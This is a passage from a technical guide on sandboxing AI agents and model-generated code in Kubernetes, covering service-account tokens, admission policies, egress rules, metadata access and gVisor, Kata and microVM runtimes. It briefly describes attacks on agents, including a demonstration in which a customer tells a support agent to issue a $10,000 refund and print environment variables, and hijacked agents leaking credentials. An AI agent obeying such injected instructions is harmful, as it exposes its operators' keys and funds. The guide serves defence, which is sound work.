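Several agent products use a similar layout. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* makes `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` read-only and leaves `/sandbox` and `/tmp` writable. Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a process can use, enforces as much of this policy as the node's kernel supports. kagent's *Agent Sandbox* limits writes to the working directory and `/tmp`. The template in Cloudfleet's *Agent Sandbox* uses the Kubernetes field `readOnlyRootFilesystem`.

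System package managers such as `apt` are harder to accommodate because they write to `/usr`, `/etc` and `/var`, and mounting an empty volume over one of these directories would hide the image's own files. An agent that needs `apt` can use a prebuilt image or run with a writable root filesystem in the separate Kubernetes namespace for agents that are root only inside a user namespace. The writable layer is an acceptable risk there if each pod serves one task and has an `ephemeral-storage` limit. Code interpreters don't need `apt`, so their Kubernetes namespace should require a read-only root filesystem.

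### How a token gets into a pod

A built-in admission controller named ServiceAccount adds the service-account token to pods. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the controller assigns the `default` account to any pod that doesn't have one specified, and it rejects the pod if its account doesn't exist. It then adds a projected volume and mounts it in every container at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. The volume contains the token, the certificates for verifying the API server, and the pod's namespace. The kubelet requests the token from the API server and replaces it before it expires.

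An operator can turn off automatic token mounting by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or on the pod. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* states that the pod's value takes precedence if both are set. Setting the field to `false` on every service account therefore changes only the default, because a pod's author can still set it to `true` and receive a token. *Managing Service Accounts* is easy to misread on this point because it describes the controller as adding the token if neither field is `false`, which suggests that the account's setting is final.

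File permissions don't keep the service-account token from untrusted code, because the code runs as a user that can read the token file. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), the design document for the current tokens, specifies that only the pod's user can read the file if every container runs as that user. Otherwise, the pod's shared file group can read it, or everyone can if the pod has no such group.

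#### How long a token works

Each token specifies a lifetime and an audience, the system that should accept it. For an automatically mounted token, the audience is the API server. The kubelet requests a token that lasts about an hour, but by default the API server issues one that lasts a year. According to the design document, the extension is meant to protect older programs that read the token once and never reload it.

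The sample token in Kubernetes' current documentation shows this extension. It expires exactly 365 days after it was issued (from 1700077413 to 1731613413, in seconds). Its `warnafter` time is 3,607 seconds after issue, which is the lifetime the kubelet requested. The API server's metrics record any use after that time as a stale token.

Although the token can last up to a year, the API server also ties it to its pod and stops accepting it 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, which normally includes the grace period for shutting down. A token stolen from a code interpreter is therefore useless soon after the pod is deleted, but one from a coding agent's pod may work for as long as that pod exists, up to the one-year limit.

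After a Job finishes, its pods stay in the API until a person or a controller deletes them, and their tokens remain valid in the meantime. Setting `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` on the Job makes Kubernetes delete it and its pods automatically. Administrators can also end the one-year token extension by starting the API server with `--service-account-extend-token-expiration=false`, after checking the stale-token metric for programs that would break.

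#### What a token permits

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what the holder of a token can do. A Role lists permitted actions in one namespace, and a RoleBinding grants them to an account. ClusterRole and ClusterRoleBinding do the same for the whole cluster. *Servicekonten in Kubernetes absichern*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, warns about long-lived tokens and broad rights. Its description of an account's rights as limited to its own namespace is wrong for any account with a ClusterRoleBinding.

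*KubeFence* (2025) points out that RBAC doesn't inspect the contents of a specification, so if an account can create pods, only the admission policy limits the settings it can request.

An attacker who escapes a container can also use the service accounts of other pods on the node. *KubeCap* (2026) describes earlier research in which such an attacker uses the over-privileged account of an operator pod, which manages Kubernetes objects, to create or change pods on other nodes.

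This command lists the permissions of the default account in a namespace called `generated-code`:

```
kubectl auth can-i --list -n generated-code \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:generated-code:default
```

A service account's permissions can change while its pods are running, because a new RoleBinding takes effect immediately. Agent Sandbox has a sample Gatekeeper policy that rejects a RoleBinding for any account a sandbox is using. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy couldn't do this because it can't look up which accounts are in use. The sample policy checks a RoleBinding only when someone creates or changes it, so operators still need to review those that existed before the sandbox started.

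### Why `automountServiceAccountToken` is not enough

Many ready-made checks look only at the automatic-mounting field. Datree, a tool that scans configuration files, has a rule that fails a pod if the field is missing or `true`. The following pod would pass that rule and still receive a token:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: script
    image: registry.example/python-runner:1.4
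    volumeMounts:
    - name: identity
      mountPath: /var/run/identity
  volumes:
  - name: identity
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
```

Here the author has turned off the automatic token and explicitly requested another. The requested token has the same permissions, and its audience is the API server because the author didn't specify a different one.

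A pod can also use an old-style token stored in a Secret. Older versions of Kubernetes created these Secrets automatically, and anyone with permission to create Secrets can still make one by annotating it with a service account's name. The control plane then fills in a token that never expires. Since v1.29, Kubernetes has invalidated automatically created tokens that go unused for a year, but not manually created ones.

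| Token | Expiry | What the finished pod specification contains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | One year by default, or when the pod is deleted | A projected volume with a `serviceAccountToken` source |
| Explicit | As requested, at least ten minutes, or when the pod is deleted | The same |
| Old-style | Never | The name of a Secret |

A single rule can catch the first two because Kubernetes adds the automatic token before validating rules run. Kubernetes classifies the ServiceAccount controller as both mutating and validating, and its source documentation, *package serviceaccount*, lists separate functions for the two phases. According to *Managing Service Accounts*, the controller modifies the pod to add the token's volume, which is possible only in the mutating phase. A validating rule can therefore check the automatic token as an ordinary entry in `spec.volumes`.

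An operator can confirm this with `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -o yaml -f pod.yaml`. The API server runs admission and returns the resulting pod without storing it. For a pod that hasn't opted out, the output includes a volume whose name starts with `kube-api-access`.

This expression rejects both kinds of projected token, along with every volume that contains a Secret:

```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
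  !has(v.secret) &&
  (!has(v.projected) || !has(v.projected.sources) ||
    v.projected.sources.all(s,
      !has(s.serviceAccountToken) &&
      !has(s.podCertificate) &&
      !has(s.secret))))
```

The `podCertificate` source gives a pod a private key and a certificate, which can also serve as an identity. The rule has to ban all Secret volumes because a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't look up a Secret to see whether it contains a token. If some pods need a particular Secret, the rule can allow it by name.

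Requiring `automountServiceAccountToken: false` is still worthwhile because someone who forgets the field can then get an error about the missing setting, rather than one about a projected volume that doesn't appear in their file.

The Agent Sandbox policy needs both rules for a different reason. It checks Sandbox objects, but the ServiceAccount controller adds the automatic token only to pods, so that token isn't in the Sandbox's volume list. The policy therefore has to check `automountServiceAccountToken` for automatic tokens and the volume list for explicit ones. The policy doesn't apply to pods that someone creates directly, and it has no rule against `secret` volumes.

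### Secrets in the pod

A pod can use any Secret in its namespace, even if its service account has no permission to read Secrets. The kubelet fetches the Secret for the pod, and RBAC checks only whether the user creating the pod may create pods. The Kubernetes documentation recommends separate namespaces to isolate access to mounted Secrets. Untrusted code is best run in a namespace that contains no Secrets except those needed to pull images. The service that starts the code should keep its own credentials elsewhere.

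Secrets often reach containers through environment variables, which all code in the container can normally read. In a Google demonstration described in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to issue a $10,000 refund and run Python code that prints the environment variables. If the agent runs generated code in its own environment, the output could include its API keys. Google's design runs the code in a separate gVisor sandbox with no network access, limited memory and CPU, and a five-second timeout.

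Generated code should run in a different pod from the agent that requested it. DevToCash warns against the common shortcut of running the script as a child process in the agent's pod, where it can access the language model key, the tokens for other tools and the service-account token.

An admission rule can reject environment variables that refer to Secrets:

```
object.spec.containers.all(c,
  !has(c.envFrom) &&
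  (!has(c.env) || c.env.all(e,
    !has(e.valueFrom) || !has(e.valueFrom.secretKeyRef))))
```

The rule bans `envFrom`, which imports a whole Secret or ConfigMap, but it can't detect a password typed into the specification as plain text. A stricter rule would allow only certain variable names, such as `HOME` and `PATH`, which is practical for a code interpreter with a fixed set of inputs. Cloudfleet also sets `enableServiceLinks: false`, which removes variables that list the addresses of services in the namespace. Those addresses aren't secret, but a script that analyses a spreadsheet doesn't need them.

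#### Credentials that stay outside the pod

Coding agents often need to use a credential, for example to push changes to a Git repository. A proxy outside the pod can add the credential to approved requests so that the agent never sees it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the consultancy KloudStax recommends combining a proxy with short-lived credentials, which limit how long a leaked credential is useful. He warns that an agent with a short-lived token may also have a refresh token, which can obtain new ones and is effectively a long-lived secret.

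A proxy that adds a credential to every request doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the access that credential grants. Thakker therefore recommends a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

The list of destinations must still be enforced when the agent's configuration changes. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs and keeps their credentials in a proxy on the host. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, that could let a changed third-party add-on send credentials to destinations the developer hadn't approved. It affected 13 integrations, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic, and version 0.55.0 fixed it. The researcher demonstrated the flaw with a test credential, and the report does not confirm widespread exploitation. Exploiting the flaw didn't require code to escape the microVM, so a stronger sandbox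 would not have helped.

### Cloud identities and the metadata address

Pods on a cloud provider may have access to storage, databases and other services outside the cluster. Providers offer workload identity, which exchanges a pod's service-account token for temporary cloud credentials. The cloud service can verify the token because the API server publishes the necessary public keys.

Some forms of workload identity use a projected token whose audience is the cloud service. A mutating webhook usually adds the token volume, so the rule against projected tokens applies to it too. If a trusted pod needs such a token, the pod spec should request a specific audience and a short lifetime. The Kubernetes API server then rejects the token because it was issued for a different audience. The short lifetime limits how long an outside service that verifies tokens without contacting the API server may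 keep accepting one after the pod is gone.

On Google Kubernetes Engine, banning token volumes doesn't stop pods from getting cloud credentials. A program on the node identifies the pod that sends a request and returns credentials for that pod's service account. To prevent this, the operator has to give untrusted pods a service account with no cloud permissions and block their access to the program's address.

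The node also has its own cloud identity. On the major clouds, software on a virtual machine can request the machine's credentials from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. This link-local address works only from the machine itself, and the service often requires no other proof of identity. Pods send traffic through their node, so they can often reach the service too. The credentials may permit pulling private images or reading storage, depending on the roles the administrator gave the node.

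No pod field blocks access to the metadata service. A pod with `hostNetwork: false` has its own network and can still send requests there unless another control stops it, although the Agent Sandbox policy page says this setting blocks the service. The project's later changes support this reading. According to its release notes, templates without a network policy now get one that blocks the metadata server, internal cluster addresses and the surrounding private network. The GKE tutorial *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* also uses a NetworkPolicy to keep sandbox pods from reaching the metadata address.

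The ban on `hostNetwork` is still necessary, because most network plugins don't apply network policies to pods on the node's network. Some clouds also offer a control on the node. AWS, for example, lets administrators limit metadata responses to one network hop, so they normally don't reach pods with their own network. Reducing the node's cloud permissions limits the damage if both controls fail.

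### Default-deny egress

The simplest network rule for untrusted code blocks all outgoing connections, known as egress:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-egress
  namespace: generated-code
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

The empty `podSelector` covers every pod in the namespace, whereas a policy that selects pods by label would miss a pod whose author left the label out. The policy normally stops a script from contacting the API server, the metadata service or an outside server, so a credential that the admission rules fail to block is much harder to use or steal.

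The policy also blocks DNS, and DevToCash recommends leaving it blocked because code can hide data in the names it looks up. Docker's own sandboxes are less strict. Their built-in resolver answers queries but applies the network policy to them.

NetworkPolicies can only add permissions to each other. If a second policy allows connections to all addresses, it reopens the metadata address even though the first one blocks everything. A policy that allows internet access therefore has to exclude the link-local range and the cluster's internal ranges itself:

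```yaml
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except:
        - 169.254.0.0/16
        - 10.0.0.0/8
        - 172.16.0.0/12
        - 192.168.0.0/16
```

Blocking internal addresses doesn't stop code from sending data to the public internet. An open-access preset for NVIDIA's agent sandbox blocks the metadata range, but NVIDIA says an agent can still send workspace files or any credentials it can read to any server it can reach on the permitted ports.

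Operators should test the rules from a pod in the namespace, especially whether the pod can reach the metadata address. A NetworkPolicy doesn't block traffic between a pod and its own node, and some providers run part of their metadata service on the node. The cluster also needs a network plugin that enforces policies. Agent Sandbox's guidance for users of Microsoft's Kubernetes service is to choose one when they create the cluster. Installing AWS Labs' agent sandbox doesn't set up egress control, which AWS Labs supplies as a separate example.

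Package installation conflicts with default-deny egress as well as with the read-only root filesystem. An agent that runs `pip install` has to reach a package registry, and Thakker lists package installs and URL parameters as ways data can leave. Code could put stolen data in the name of a package it requests, or upload its own package if the registry accepts uploads. An internal mirror that holds approved packages and doesn't forward unknown requests reduces this risk. The NetworkPolicy can then allow egress only to the mirror.

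## How gVisor, Kata Containers and microVMs run a pod

Admission rules can't remove the risk of a flaw in the node's kernel, so gVisor and Kata Containers each put a second kernel between the pod and the node's kernel. gVisor's kernel is an ordinary program on the node that imitates Linux. Kata uses a real Linux kernel inside a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices that starts fast and uses little memory.

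Large agent services use both gVisor and microVMs. Google Cloud built Agent Sandbox on gVisor, and it also supports Kata. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in microVMs, names Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B among the platforms that give each agent its own microVM. On such platforms, the agent's control program runs in the same microVM as the code the agent writes, so the microVM separates customers from each other but doesn't separate an agent from that code.

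### Selecting a runtime with RuntimeClass

A RuntimeClass is a cluster-wide object that links a name pod authors can use to a runtime configuration on the nodes. Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* describes only two essential fields, the object's name and its handler. This example also sets where the pods may run and how much extra memory and CPU each one needs:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
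metadata:
  name: kata
handler: kata
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    node-restriction.kubernetes.io/runtime: kata
  tolerations:
  - key: untrusted-code
    operator: Exists
    effect: NoSchedule
overhead:
  podFixed:
    memory: 120Mi
    cpu: 250m
```

The handler is the name of a configuration that an administrator has set up in the node's container runtime. In containerd 2.x, it is a section of `/etc/containerd/config.toml`, and containerd 1.x uses a different plugin name in the heading:

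```toml
[plugins.'io.containerd.cri.v1.runtime'.containerd.runtimes.kata]
  runtime_type = "io.containerd.kata.v2"
```

A pod selects the class with `runtimeClassName: kata`. Kubernetes then handles the pod as follows:

1. During admission, the built-in RuntimeClass controller looks up the class and adds its scheduling rules and overhead to the pod.
2. The scheduler chooses a node that matches those rules and has room for the pod and its overhead.
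3. The kubelet looks up the class again and passes the handler's name to containerd in the RunPodSandbox call.
4. containerd starts the pod with the configuration of that name.

#### Missing and unknown classes

A pod that doesn't specify a RuntimeClass runs under the node's default handler, usually runc, which runs it on the host's kernel. Kubernetes doesn't warn the pod's author about this. *KEP-585* (2018), the Kubernetes design proposal for RuntimeClass, deliberately doesn't restrict who can use which class, so an operator needs a separate admission rule to require one.

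Naming an unknown class is less dangerous because Kubernetes doesn't fall back to the default runtime. The RuntimeClass controller rejects a pod that names a class that doesn't exist. If an administrator deletes the class after admission but before the pod starts, the kubelet marks the pod as failed. If the class exists but the node doesn't have its handler, the container runtime returns an error and the pod doesn't run.

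The API server can't check what a handler does. If the `kata` section on one node points to runc by mistake, pods start there as ordinary containers without an error. An operator can catch this by running `uname -r` in a test pod and comparing the result with the node's kernel version in `kubectl get nodes -o wide`. If they match, the pod is almost certainly using the host's kernel.

Only cluster administrators should be able to create or delete RuntimeClasses. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to an existing class's handler, but someone could delete the `kata` class and create another of the same name that uses runc.

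#### Scheduling constraints

If a RuntimeClass has no `scheduling` field, Kubernetes assumes that every node supports the class. If the field is set, the pod can run only on nodes that have the labels required by both the pod and the class, and the RuntimeClass controller rejects the pod if those requirements conflict. The example's label has the prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`, which Kubernetes prevents a kubelet from using in labels on its own node. An attacker who controls an ordinary node therefore can't use the kubelet's credentials to make that node eligible for sandboxed pods.

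The tolerations let sandboxed pods run on nodes that an administrator has tainted, or marked as off limits to other pods. This keeps most trusted services away from untrusted code, but any pod's author can add the same toleration and have the pod run on those nodes too.

#### Declared overhead

A virtual machine needs memory for its guest kernel and for the program that runs it, in addition to what the containers request. Kubernetes accounts for that memory through the `overhead` field. Kubernetes' *Pod Overhead* gives the example of a pod whose two containers together request 2 CPUs and 200 MiB. With an overhead of 0.25 CPUs and 120 MiB, the scheduler looks for a node with 2.25 CPUs and 320 MiB free. The overhead also counts towards the namespace's quota and raises the limit on the pod's cgroup.

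The 120 MiB in that page is a sample value, and the administrator has to replace it with a measured one. If the figure is too low, the scheduler may put more pods on a node than its memory can hold. Pod authors can't lower it, because the controller rejects a pod submitted with its own overhead value. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-688*, a pod keeps the overhead it received at admission even if someone later changes or deletes the class, so a corrected figure applies only to new pods.

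### A file read in an ordinary container

When the spreadsheet script reads `/work/sales.csv`, Python makes one system call to open the file and another to read it. In an ordinary container, both calls go straight to the host kernel. The kernel runs its usual checks, finds the data in memory or fetches it from disk, and copies it to the script.

runc takes no part in the read, because it exits once the container has started. This makes ordinary containers fast, but untrusted code can reach every part of the host kernel behind the calls its seccomp profile allows, including file systems, networking and memory management.

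### A file read in gVisor

gVisor runs a program called the Sentry on the node as the sandbox's kernel. The Sentry has its own versions of Linux's file systems, network stack, memory management and process table, written in Go. When the script asks for its process ID, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table without calling the host. gVisor never passes a system call through unchanged, so sandboxed programs can use only the Linux features that its developers have rebuilt.

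gVisor needs some way to intercept the script's calls. The default method, Systrap, uses seccomp to stop each call and hand it to the Sentry. An alternative uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that gives programs access to the processor's virtualization features.

A separate process on the node, the Gofer, prepares the container's files. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer opens each directory that the container may use and passes the open handle to the Sentry. The script's read then takes three steps:

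1. Systrap intercepts the call to open `/work/sales.csv`, and the Sentry checks the path and the script's permissions.
2. The Sentry opens the file through the handle for `/work`. Its own seccomp filter requires an option that refuses to follow symbolic links on the host.
3. When the script reads the file, the Sentry gets the data from the host kernel and copies it into the script's memory.

This arrangement, called directfs, is the default. Before it, the Sentry had no permission to open files itself and sent the Gofer a message for every file operation. gVisor (2023) introduced directfs because those messages were slow. The change gave the Sentry more host system calls and two capabilities that bypass file permissions, so the design now relies less on seccomp and more on Linux's file isolation. Operators can restore the stricter arrangement by starting gVisor with `--directfs=false`, but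 file access is then slower.

gVisor normally stores changes to the root filesystem in a separate layer, in a hidden file in the container's root directory. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, this lets Kubernetes count the changes towards the container's `ephemeral-storage` limit. gVisor can also load an image in the read-only EROFS format into the Sentry's address space and read its files without making file system calls to the host.

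An attacker in gVisor first faces the Sentry, which is written in Go. Go prevents most of the memory errors that make C kernels exploitable, but the Sentry can still contain logic errors. According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, to take over the node. A flaw in the Sentry alone still matters, because the Sentry holds handles to the pod's volumes. gVisor also doesn't protect against processor side-channel attacks such as Spectre, or against a containerd flaw that causes a container to start without gVisor.

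### A file read in Kata Containers

Kata Containers connects Kubernetes to a virtual machine monitor, the program on the node that creates a virtual machine and provides its devices. Firecracker, one such monitor, doesn't handle pods or container images, so a cluster needs Kata or similar software to use it.

When containerd selects the Kata handler, Kata starts a virtual machine monitor, which boots a virtual machine with its own guest kernel. An agent inside the virtual machine then creates the pod's containers. All containers in the pod share that guest kernel, so the virtual machine gives a trusted helper container no extra protection from untrusted code in the same pod.

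In a common configuration, Kata shares the container's files through virtio-fs, a file system designed for virtual machines:

1. The script's call goes to the guest kernel, which checks the path and permissions much as the host kernel would for an ordinary container.
2. If the file isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel puts a request in a queue that it shares with the host.
3. A program on the host called virtiofsd takes the request from the queue, reads the file with ordinary system calls, and returns the data through shared memory.

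Kata can also give the VM a virtual disk. The guest kernel then runs the file system and requests only numbered blocks from the host, so the host doesn't have to interpret file names that an attacker chose. But a virtual disk doesn't suit a directory that several pods use at once.

An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls everything in the virtual machine but is still outside the host. The remaining targets are the virtual devices, the monitor, virtiofsd, KVM and the part of Kata that exchanges messages with the agent. Together they normally expose much less code than the full Linux system-call interface. A flaw in KVM could be especially serious because KVM runs inside the host kernel.

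### How much of the host each design uses

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted how many different system calls five sandbox products made to the host. They ran each product with its default settings on the same physical server. One test repeated an `echo` command 100 times, and the other repeated a Python command that imports pandas and NumPy, two data-analysis libraries.

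| Product and engine | Different calls, `echo` | Different calls, Python | Calls the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | 5 | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown |
| E2B, Firecracker | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| microsandbox, libkrun | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| Daytona, runc | 57 | 62 | No filter |

The filter matters most after an attacker has taken over the Sentry or the monitor, because it limits which host calls they can make. Two of the three microVM products had a filter on most or all of the monitor's threads, but microsandbox had none, so not every microVM product has this second layer.

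The runc row overstates the exposure of a Restricted pod because Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode and without seccomp. The study did not test Kata, whose file-sharing program would add calls. The numbers also exclude the code that KVM runs inside the kernel. They support a rough ordering, with ordinary containers the most exposed, but do not show that five calls are safer than thirteen.

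### QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker

Kata can use several monitors, and the choice determines which pods it can run:

| | QEMU | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | C | Rust | Rust |
| Virtual devices | Very wide range, including old PC hardware | Mostly modern virtio devices | A handful, such as disk, network and console |
| Container files in Kata | Shared directory or virtual disk | Shared directory or virtual disk | Virtual disk |
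| Adding CPU or memory after start | Yes | Yes | Not in Kata's usual setup |
| GPU passthrough | Yes | Yes | No |

QEMU supports the most hardware and features, but it has the most code. A Kata virtual machine uses only a small part of QEMU's devices, which exposes less of that code to attack. Cloud Hypervisor omits most old devices and keeps the features that Kata pods commonly need.

Firecracker has the smallest set of devices. Kata has to set a Firecracker machine's size when the machine starts, and containerd needs an image store that can supply virtual disks. These limits matter little for a code interpreter with a fixed memory limit and no shared directories. A coding agent with a shared workspace is easier to run on Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU.

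Kata Containers and microVMs need KVM and a processor with virtualization support. They can run on bare-metal hosts, which are physical machines without a cloud provider's virtual machine in between. Some providers also offer nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run another, so *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) goes too far in arguing that microVMs must run on bare metal. But nested machines are usually slower, and many node types don't support them. gVisor with Systrap runs in an ordinary cloud virtual machine, which may settle the choice for a managed cluster before anyone compares security.

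### Start time

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time from the start of a sandbox to a running container:

| System | Start time |
|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s |

The paper presents Edera, a competing product, so its authors had a reason to highlight the other systems' delays. The Firecracker result is also slower than the boot time of about 125 milliseconds that Amazon's engineers reported in 2020, but the older figure covers only booting the virtual machine, while the newer one includes starting the container. The full time is more useful to an operator, although it depends heavily on the image and the node.

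MicroVMs take longer to start partly because the host can't reuse much from one machine to the next. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that each machine needs its own virtual processors, network interface, disks and memory layout. Services therefore often start one machine, save its state as a snapshot, and restore copies from that snapshot.

gVisor can do the same. Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Blink and it's back*, restored a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk and in 71 milliseconds when the host already had the snapshot in memory. These are the gVisor project's own figures, and they show that storage can matter more than the choice of sandbox.

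Short scripts often wait for packages to load, and a snapshot can also avoid this delay by including programs that have already loaded them. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026) uses a set of small snapshots that together cover most scripts, because a single snapshot with every likely package is large and slow to load. With a set planned from 15,000 public and model-written scripts, it reduced start time by a factor of 3 to 22 and total run time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, compared with existing methods that used the same amount of storage.

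Operators should take a snapshot before any untrusted code or customer credential enters the sandbox. Otherwise, every copy will contain it.

### Speed and compatibility

A system call takes longer in gVisor than in an ordinary container because gVisor has to stop the script and switch to the Sentry. Arithmetic on a table already in memory makes few system calls and runs at nearly normal speed. Installing a package with thousands of small files makes many system calls, so the delay is easier to notice. In Kata, the guest kernel handles most calls inside the virtual machine, and the main delays occur when a program uses the disk or network.

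In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's Python test, gVisor made about 1.3 million calls to the host, while Firecracker made fewer than 17,000 because its guest kernel handled the rest. These counts don't show how much slower a script would run.

Published timings for gVisor's file access are mostly out of date. In August 2026, gVisor developer Zach Koopmans told a user who had asked about disk results that the project's performance guide was about six years old and predated Systrap (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). In 2023, directfs reduced the running time of gVisor's sample workloads by 12%, but that figure compares two versions of gVisor and doesn't include ordinary containers. Operators who care about disk speed need to test their own workload.

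#### Memory performance

*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured how much memory-heavy programs slow each other down. One program ran for 80 minutes while the researchers added a competing program every ten minutes, up to seven. They repeated the test three times on the host itself, with runc, with gVisor and with Firecracker.

gVisor was slower than runc from the start, because it translates memory addresses at two levels, from the script to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. The growing load slowed programs on the host and under runc and gVisor, partly because they competed for the host kernel's memory locks. Firecracker was slow at first, while the host supplied the guest's memory, and then stayed steady. A second kernel therefore doesn't always protect one customer's speed from another's workload.

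*Goldilocks Isolation* also found that memory copying was slower under gVisor and Firecracker, while Kata's speed was close to Docker's. Kata can use Firecracker, so results for one virtual machine monitor don't apply to every Kata installation.

#### Programs that fail under gVisor

gVisor's incomplete copy of Linux can also make a program fail. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents, and Tan and colleagues compared gVisor with runc on 74,379 programming tasks. Under runc, 86.78% passed. gVisor's rate was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found.

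gVisor's small lead over runc probably comes from tests that fail at random under either runtime. But the comparison is good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary development work. It covers only correctness. The engineers had also used these same tasks to fix gVisor, so other software may reveal new gaps.

The failures often had specific causes. gVisor lacked `copy_file_range`, a call for copying data between files, and a bug in another call made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Other failures were not caused by gVisor. An Android build often failed under gVisor because two of the build's steps interfered with each other, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. The engineers recommend repeating any failed task under runc before blaming the sandbox. If the task runs untrusted code, that test should be done on an isolated machine.

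Kata avoids most of these gaps because its guest kernel is Linux. Programs can still fail if they need access to a device on the node or a kernel module that the guest lacks.

### How many pods fit on a node

A 64 GiB node has 65,536 MiB of memory. Ignoring what the system reserves, it can hold 128 pods that request 512 MiB each. If each pod also carries 120 MiB of overhead, it needs 632 MiB, and only 103 fit. The loss depends on the size of the pod:

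| Memory per pod | Pods without overhead | Pods with 120 MiB of overhead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MiB | 512 | 264 | 48% |
| 512 MiB | 128 | 103 | 20% |
| 2 GiB | 32 | 30 | 6% |

Memory isn't always the limit on pod count. The kubelet accepts 110 pods by default, so in the 512 MiB example the choice is between 110 pods and 103 unless an administrator raises that default. The sample CPU overhead of 250m per pod can matter more. With 103 pods, it reserves 25.75 CPUs before their containers request any. A 16-CPU node would run out after at most 64 pods.

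Production systems fit more sandboxes on a node by allocating more CPU and memory than it has, because most sandboxes are idle. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system the AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents. About 90% of its sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested CPU on average over one week. The company's nodes have run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs each.

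The two groups may have run different tasks, so the fourfold difference is not a controlled measurement of microVM overhead. But DeepSeek found that microVMs waste memory. The guest kernel keeps inactive data because the guest appears to have plenty of memory, and the host can't easily identify which pages the guest no longer needs. The waste lasts as long as the sandbox, so a coding agent that runs for hours ties up memory for longer than a short script does. gVisor can return memory to the host while it runs, which suits it to large numbers of mostly idle pods.

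### GPUs in sandboxed pods

Most model-generated code needs no GPU. The language model may run on one, but a script it writes to analyse a spreadsheet or test a program normally runs on a CPU. Tencent's comparison likewise covered CPU work. Operators should reserve GPUs for tasks such as training a model or testing GPU code, because every method of sharing a GPU gives untrusted code access to more of the host.

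In an ordinary container, a program opens the GPU's device files and sends commands directly to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel. gVisor puts a component called nvproxy between the program and the driver. For each command, nvproxy checks whether it supports the command, translates the memory addresses and file handles inside where necessary, and forwards the command to the same host driver.

Commands that nvproxy doesn't support never reach the driver, so an attacker can't exploit flaws in the features that need them. But gVisor's *GPU Support* warns that an attacker can still exploit a flaw in any feature that nvproxy forwards. nvproxy also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU uses for direct transfers. A cluster that gives gVisor pods a GPU therefore has to install driver updates as promptly as one that uses ordinary containers.

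nvproxy supports only certain driver versions, and a driver update may have to wait for a matching gVisor release. By default, it allows computing and monitoring functions but not graphics or video, and enabling those exposes more of the driver. It works with Google Kubernetes Engine's GPU plugin but may not work in other Kubernetes environments.

Kata gives the whole GPU to the virtual machine, usually through a Linux feature called VFIO. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes the same method for Docker's sandboxes. The host attaches the GPU to VFIO instead of its normal driver, and the software in the virtual machine controls the hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's driver then gains control of the guest kernel rather than the host's.

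The attacker can still reach the GPU, the monitor's code for it, and VFIO. The processor's IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can access, has to keep the GPU out of the host's memory. The host also has to reset the GPU before another pod uses it, but a reset may not undo changes to the GPU's firmware.

Passthrough normally dedicates a GPU to one pod, which is wasteful if a script uses it for only a few seconds. It also requires QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, so an operator who chose Firecracker for its small set of devices needs a second RuntimeClass for GPU work.

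## Requiring a sandboxed runtime, and the rules it does not replace

A pod can meet the Restricted Pod Security Standard and still run directly on the node's kernel, because none of the standards checks `runtimeClassName`. An operator who wants untrusted code to run under gVisor or Kata Containers has to write a separate rule. That rule makes some limits on privilege less important, but the bans on host directories and API tokens matter just as much.

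### Why the standards don't require a sandbox

Kubernetes has no standard definition of a sandboxed runtime, and its API has no standard way to mark a pod as sandboxed. A pod specification only names a RuntimeClass, and the names differ between clusters. Agent Sandbox uses `kata-vm-isolation` in its example for Microsoft's Kubernetes service, while Red Hat (2026) uses `kata` and `kata-remote`. An administrator could create a class called `secure` that points to runc. A standard that applies to every cluster therefore has no fixed value to check.

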